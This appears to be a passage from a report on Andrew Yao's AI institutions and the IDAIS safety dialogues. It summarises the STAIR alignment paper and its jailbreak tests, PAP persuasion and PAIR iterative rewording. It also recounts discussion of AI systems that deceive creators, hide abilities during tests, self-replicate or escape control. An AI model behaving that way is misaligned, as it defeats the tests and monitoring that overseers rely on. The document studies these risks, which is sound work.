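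Yao still led the Tsinghua College of AI in July 2026, according to its home page, and that spring the university's Institute for AI Industry Research still listed him as dean of IIIS. Running both makes it easier for him to divide the work between them. In practice, IIIS has the undergraduates and the quantum laboratories, while the college has the graduate programmes in AI and most of the new posts. Their research overlaps because both study the theory of AI and plan work on quantum computing.

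The computer science department also overlaps with them. In April 2026 it held an AI forum with Tsinghua's Institute for AI, a separate body under Hu Shimin, Tsinghua University reported. Yao also sits on a committee of AIR, and one of AIR's incoming doctoral students will study there and at the college at the same time. This arrangement seems to have drawn little public comment, and the college describes its relations with other departments as collaboration. Students may well benefit from a wider choice of supervisors, but the overlap makes the college harder to measure because several units can count the same professor and the same paper.

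### STAIR: teaching a model to reason before it refuses

The college's best-known piece of safety research has this problem. On 30 June 2025 the college announced an oral presentation at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, under a headline about moving from "shallow alignment" to "deliberate consideration". The headline does not name the paper, but it is almost certainly *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which deals with shallow alignment and was an oral at that conference. *STAIR* proposes a way to make language models reason about risks before they answer. Its Tsinghua authors list the College of AI as one of several affiliations, after the computer science department. Dong Yinpeng, one of the two senior authors, introduced himself as a member of the college when he presented the work at a safety workshop that April.

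The method is meant to fix the weakness that Lyu Kaifeng and his co-authors described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It is also meant to make models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they would normally refuse.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this in three stages. They first had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 20,000 prompts as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and trained a smaller model to write in this format.

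In the second stage the model produces its own training data. It writes several possible first steps for a prompt, several possible continuations of each, and so on, until it has a tree of reasoning with complete answers at the ends of the branches. The model then rates each answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, both on a scale from −1 to 1. A formula combines the two ratings into a reward:

R = S × H + 2S

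This equals S × (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always positive, a safe answer always gets a positive reward and an unsafe one a negative reward. Greater helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. For example, if someone asks how to make a weapon, a plain refusal (S = 1, H = −1) gets 1, a vague harmful answer (S = −1, H = −1) gets −1, and full instructions (S = −1, H = 1) get −3.

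The program passes these rewards back along the branches, so each reasoning step gets a value based on the answers it led to. The researchers pair better and worse steps that follow the same beginning, and train the model to make the better one more likely. They repeat the process three times, using the improved model to produce the data for the next round. Because the training rewards individual steps, the model gets feedback on where its reasoning went wrong, not only on the final answer.

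In an optional last stage, the researchers use the same trees to train a second model that judges unfinished reasoning. When a user asks a question, the main model can then explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising, though this takes more computing.

The team tested the method on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2 with 7 billion. For the main safety test, they combined StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, with two kinds of jailbreak. In PAP, the attacker uses persuasion, here by misrepresenting the purpose of the request. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewording the request until it finds a version that works. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers.

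Llama's average rose from 0.41 to 0.88, while the best competing training method reached 0.73. Qwen's rose from 0.38 to 0.85. Asking Llama to think step by step did not help, so the improvement came from the training. On a test of general helpfulness, judges also preferred Llama's answers to GPT-4's 39% of the time, up from 26%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of safety and helpfulness data cut the figure to 9%.

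Zhang and colleagues also compared their version of Llama with commercial models of the time:

| Model | PAIR | PAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama with STAIR | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Llama with STAIR and search | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The paper presents the result as comparable to Claude 3.5, which is fair for the average. Against PAIR, however, Claude did clearly better than the trained model alone and slightly better than the model with the extra search. When the search chose the best of eight answers, a reply also took about four times as long as one from the original Llama.

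Repeated rounds of training seem to matter more than the exact reward formula. Training on all the prompts in a single round gave an average of 0.73, compared with 0.88 after three rounds. Changing the formula made almost no difference, which the researchers take as support for the principles behind it. It also means that the method doesn't depend on this particular formula.

Both models in the experiments were small even for 2025, and two kinds of attack are a narrow basis for a claim about jailbreaks in general. The tests score the final answer, so a model could write something dangerous in its reasoning, refuse at the end and still get a full score. The other three safety tests count refusals, which would also reward a model that refused too much, although the better helpfulness scores make over-refusal unlikely here. The method also addresses only misuse by people, and not the danger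 that a model will pursue aims of its own, which worries many of the scientists Yao meets abroad.

### How much of the work is about safety

STAIR is a serious contribution, but safety is a small part of what the Tsinghua College of AI publicises. The college's English news page had nine items by the end of August 2025. Two announced research papers, STAIR and one about MiniCPM-V, an image-and-text model small enough to run on personal devices. None of the seven lectures the college announced between September and December 2024 had a title about safety; the subjects included robots, software development, computer vision and scientific imaging. News pages and lecture lists are a poor substitute for a full count of papers, and some of the college's adjunct professors publish safety research under other affiliations.

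IIIS's 2019 report included even less work on AI safety. The closest was a study in which Deng Dongling's group examined how attackers might fool machine learning systems that run on quantum computers.

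## The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the AI safety dialogues

Yao also built institutes outside Tsinghua. IIIS opened two with local partners in 2018, the Turing AI Institute in Nanjing and the Core Technology Institute in Xi'an. In its biography of Yao, Tsinghua University also lists the Zhongguancun Haihua Institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and says the purpose of all four is basic research inspired by AI. The Shanghai institute opened in 2020 and uses Yao's Chinese given name. It has become his base for international meetings on AI safety.

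The Qi Zhi Institute is legally a public institution, which in China means a state-sponsored body that is not a government department. It comes under the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, according to one of the institute's recruitment notices. It is also a "new R&D institution", a type of research body with freer rules on hiring and funding than older state laboratories. The commission has 36 of these on its register. The city is therefore the institute's sponsor, but much of its scientific strength comes from Tsinghua and three Shanghai universities (Fudan, Jiao Tong and Tongji). Its six main research fields include AI, cryptography and high-performance computing.

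Some staff hold posts at both the Qi Zhi Institute and IIIS. Xu Wei leads a research group at the institute and is vice dean of IIIS, and He Tianxing leads another and is an assistant professor at IIIS. Wu Yi, whom IIIS recruited from OpenAI, also publishes as a member of the Shanghai institute. In September 2025 the institute began a joint doctoral scheme with Shanghai universities and asked the Ministry of Education for its own quota of doctoral places.

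Most of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute's research is meant to make AI more capable or more useful. The 2025 news on its home page is mostly about papers at conferences on robotics, computer vision, machine learning, language processing and cryptography. The institute works with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto on driverless cars, medical AI, computer design and ways to compute with private data. The city's science commission says the institute's camera-based driver assistance is already in wide use.

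The institute's home page shows no research programme on AI safety. Cryptography and private computing protect data from attackers, which is a different problem from keeping an AI system under its developers' control. Safety appears on the page mainly in connection with the first visit to China by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and winner of the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, who came in July 2025 at Yao's invitation. The institute's known contribution to AI safety is bringing people together, and most of the technical work is done at Tsinghua.

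### Yao's reason for concern

Yao's worry comes from his background in theoretical computer science. Theorists can often prove what an algorithm will do, for example that a sorting program will correctly order every possible list. No one can prove anything comparable about a large neural network. Its developers train it on some examples and test it on others, but a good score does not rule out bad behaviour in situations they did not test. Yao told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, so safety matters more as AI becomes more general, as Jin (2025) reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

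He had spoken more bluntly a year earlier at Shanghai's World AI Conference. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as saying that people now knew how to make a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

### From Oxford to Venice

By then Yao had helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which senior scientists from China and other countries agree on a joint statement. His co-founders were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

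These four convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The participants wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity. They asked governments to curb reckless competition and set up an international process to coordinate policy on advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

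The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a proposed ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The organisers name no host for this meeting, but three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, signed the statement, as did the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance.

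The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, held the third meeting in Venice in September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that all countries benefit from it and should work on it together even if they are rivals elsewhere. They asked for international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways to verify what developers and states claim. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, describes how the guarantees would work. A developer would have to show its national authorities that a new system would not cross the Beijing red lines.

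Yao signed all three statements. Tang Jie, whose Tsinghua laboratory gave rise to Zhipu, and He Tianxing of the Qi Zhi Institute signed the Venice statement.

### Shanghai, July 2025

Inspectors can test a model against the Beijing red lines, for example by checking whether it can copy itself to another computer, but a model that can deceive its creators may also be able to hide this ability during a test. Deception was the main subject of the fourth meeting, which the Safe AI Forum held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre.

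Hinton, Yao and Russell attended, along with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy specialists included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council. The participants discussed how an AI system might deceive people and escape their control, and how developers could prevent or correct such behaviour.

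IDAIS lists 32 signatories to their statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus. Three of them, Yao, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, lead the Qi Zhi Institute or research groups there. Another signatory, Zhu Yibo, co-founded StepFun, the model company that the Yao Class graduate Yin Qi heads. Two researchers from Zhou's laboratory signed, but Zhou is not listed.

The signatories asked for three things:

- Governments should require developers to run rigorous safety evaluations, have people deliberately try to make their models misbehave, and monitor advanced models both before and after release.
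- States should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on measures added later.

The last demand is the closest to Yao's own concern about guarantees. It would also matter most if deception became common, because evaluations are much less useful when a model can recognise a test and behave well just for the test. Monitoring after release helps, but only if the people watching can tell what the model is doing.

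Much of the list had appeared in the Beijing and Venice statements, but the claim about existing systems was newer. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote, citing examples and case studies, that some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI is a Beijing safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed, so it is not neutral, but its comparison is fair. Yicai wrongly described the consensus as the first global call to keep AI under human control. The participants at Ditchley Park had called for global action against uncontrolled AI nearly two years earlier.

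After the technical sessions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. On 24 July, Yao, Hinton, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of building a framework to govern it. The official accounts do not record whether anyone raised deception or loss of control with him. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably did, because he spoke about little else in public that week.

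### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The Safe AI Forum organised it with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. A month earlier the forum's head, Fynn Heide, had taken a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues.

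In London the discussion shifted from AI systems acting on their own to people misusing them. Yao and the other signatories warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They expected the misuse of biology to follow soon after. The declaration was the first IDAIS statement with a forecast precise enough to check. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on the most advanced models and improve their ability to evaluate them.

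### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Yao's institutions also have a more official role. In late 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute to test advanced models. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese equivalent. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". This network included many of the competing groups.

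Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute both belong to the association. Tsinghua names them among the founders, alongside Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the Chinese government. The Qi Zhi Institute also co-hosted the association's launch on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Its partner in Paris was Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan directs. That institute advises on Chinese AI policy, studies how other countries govern AI and holds international conferences. Yao chairs its academic committee, so he has a formal link to both organisations behind the launch. Singer and colleagues count him among the people who built CnAISDA and see Tsinghua as its centre. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are also at the university.

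CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes and to advise the government. It brings together experts who already have access to officials, and it lets the government take part in international discussions without choosing one organisation over the others. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do so separately. It cannot make a developer change or withhold a model.

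The association's official standing was unclear for its first few months. In July 2025, it organised the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, where an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the association's founders had the government's support. At the same session, the association released updated voluntary safety commitments for companies. Five more companies joined the original 17, and all of them promised to take part in international talks on AI safety. The revised text mentions risks "in frontier fields" but does not define them.

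DeepSeek was missing from the updated commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. None of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier international promises made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by then, and companies elsewhere had a mixed record. If companies do not keep promises they signed themselves, a statement by scientists is even less likely to constrain them.

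### What the dialogues have achieved

IDAIS statements are not binding, and their signatories cannot inspect laboratories or punish companies. Most of the organisations that build the most advanced models are missing from the signatory lists for the first four meetings. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only full-time employee of a leading American developer on those lists. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun have each had at least one signatory, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have had none.

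Some of the people and institutions involved also have reasons to speed AI up. Zhipu and StepFun compete to build better models, and Yao's institutes train researchers for the same industry. The conflict is less serious for the Qi Zhi Institute than for companies working on models that could one day improve themselves. The red lines forbid particular dangerous abilities, and a better driver-assistance system has none of them. Singer and colleagues see a similar tension in Beijing, where the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

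Supporters of the dialogues reply that unofficial talks can help prepare for official ones. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research into earlier unofficial diplomacy and calls such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Heide later ran the Safe AI Forum, so he now has a professional interest in that conclusion. Noema compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped to prepare arms control agreements. Pugwash shows that scientists can influence governments, but inspectors could check nuclear treaties by counting missiles, and there is no agreed way to check what a foreign laboratory is training. The Venice signatories wanted more research on verification for this reason.

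The best argument for Yao's involvement is his access. He is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work in a letter. Few people could invite Hinton to Shanghai and sit beside him at a meeting with a Politburo member. Yao's colleagues have some access in Washington too. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes a public meeting on 30 April 2026 where Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has also signed IDAIS statements, spoke about existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the meeting, was already worried about AI, so it is weak evidence that Chinese scientists can persuade American politicians who are not.

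There is little evidence that an IDAIS statement has changed a policy. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the dialogues, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, but he named no particular rule. His remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, published by the American safety organisation FAR.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, also from FAR.AI, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines when the scientists presented them. That response did not commit the officials to anything.

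Policy has moved in the direction the scientists wanted. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. In 2025, Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi might show the influence of the people behind CnAISDA. A year later, Xi called for action to prevent a loss of control over AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about advanced AI.

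This doesn't prove that IDAIS was the cause, since Chinese officials had other sources for the same ideas. In 2021, an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published a principle that AI should always remain under human control. China also signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which mentions catastrophic harm. The first IDAIS statement came out just before that summit, probably too late to influence a text that so many governments had to agree on. It is also unclear how much effect Xi's words will have. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 speech was still waiting to see whether it would lead to more technical safety research or tighter regulation.

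The clearest parallel to the red lines is a framework for managing severe AI risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets warning thresholds and red lines for self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Most of these were on the Beijing list. A companion report applied the thresholds to 18 models. Researchers from the laboratory had signed in Venice, and it co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue that July, so it knew the IDAIS proposals. But leading developers abroad had published similar frameworks by then, and the laboratory could have taken the idea from them.
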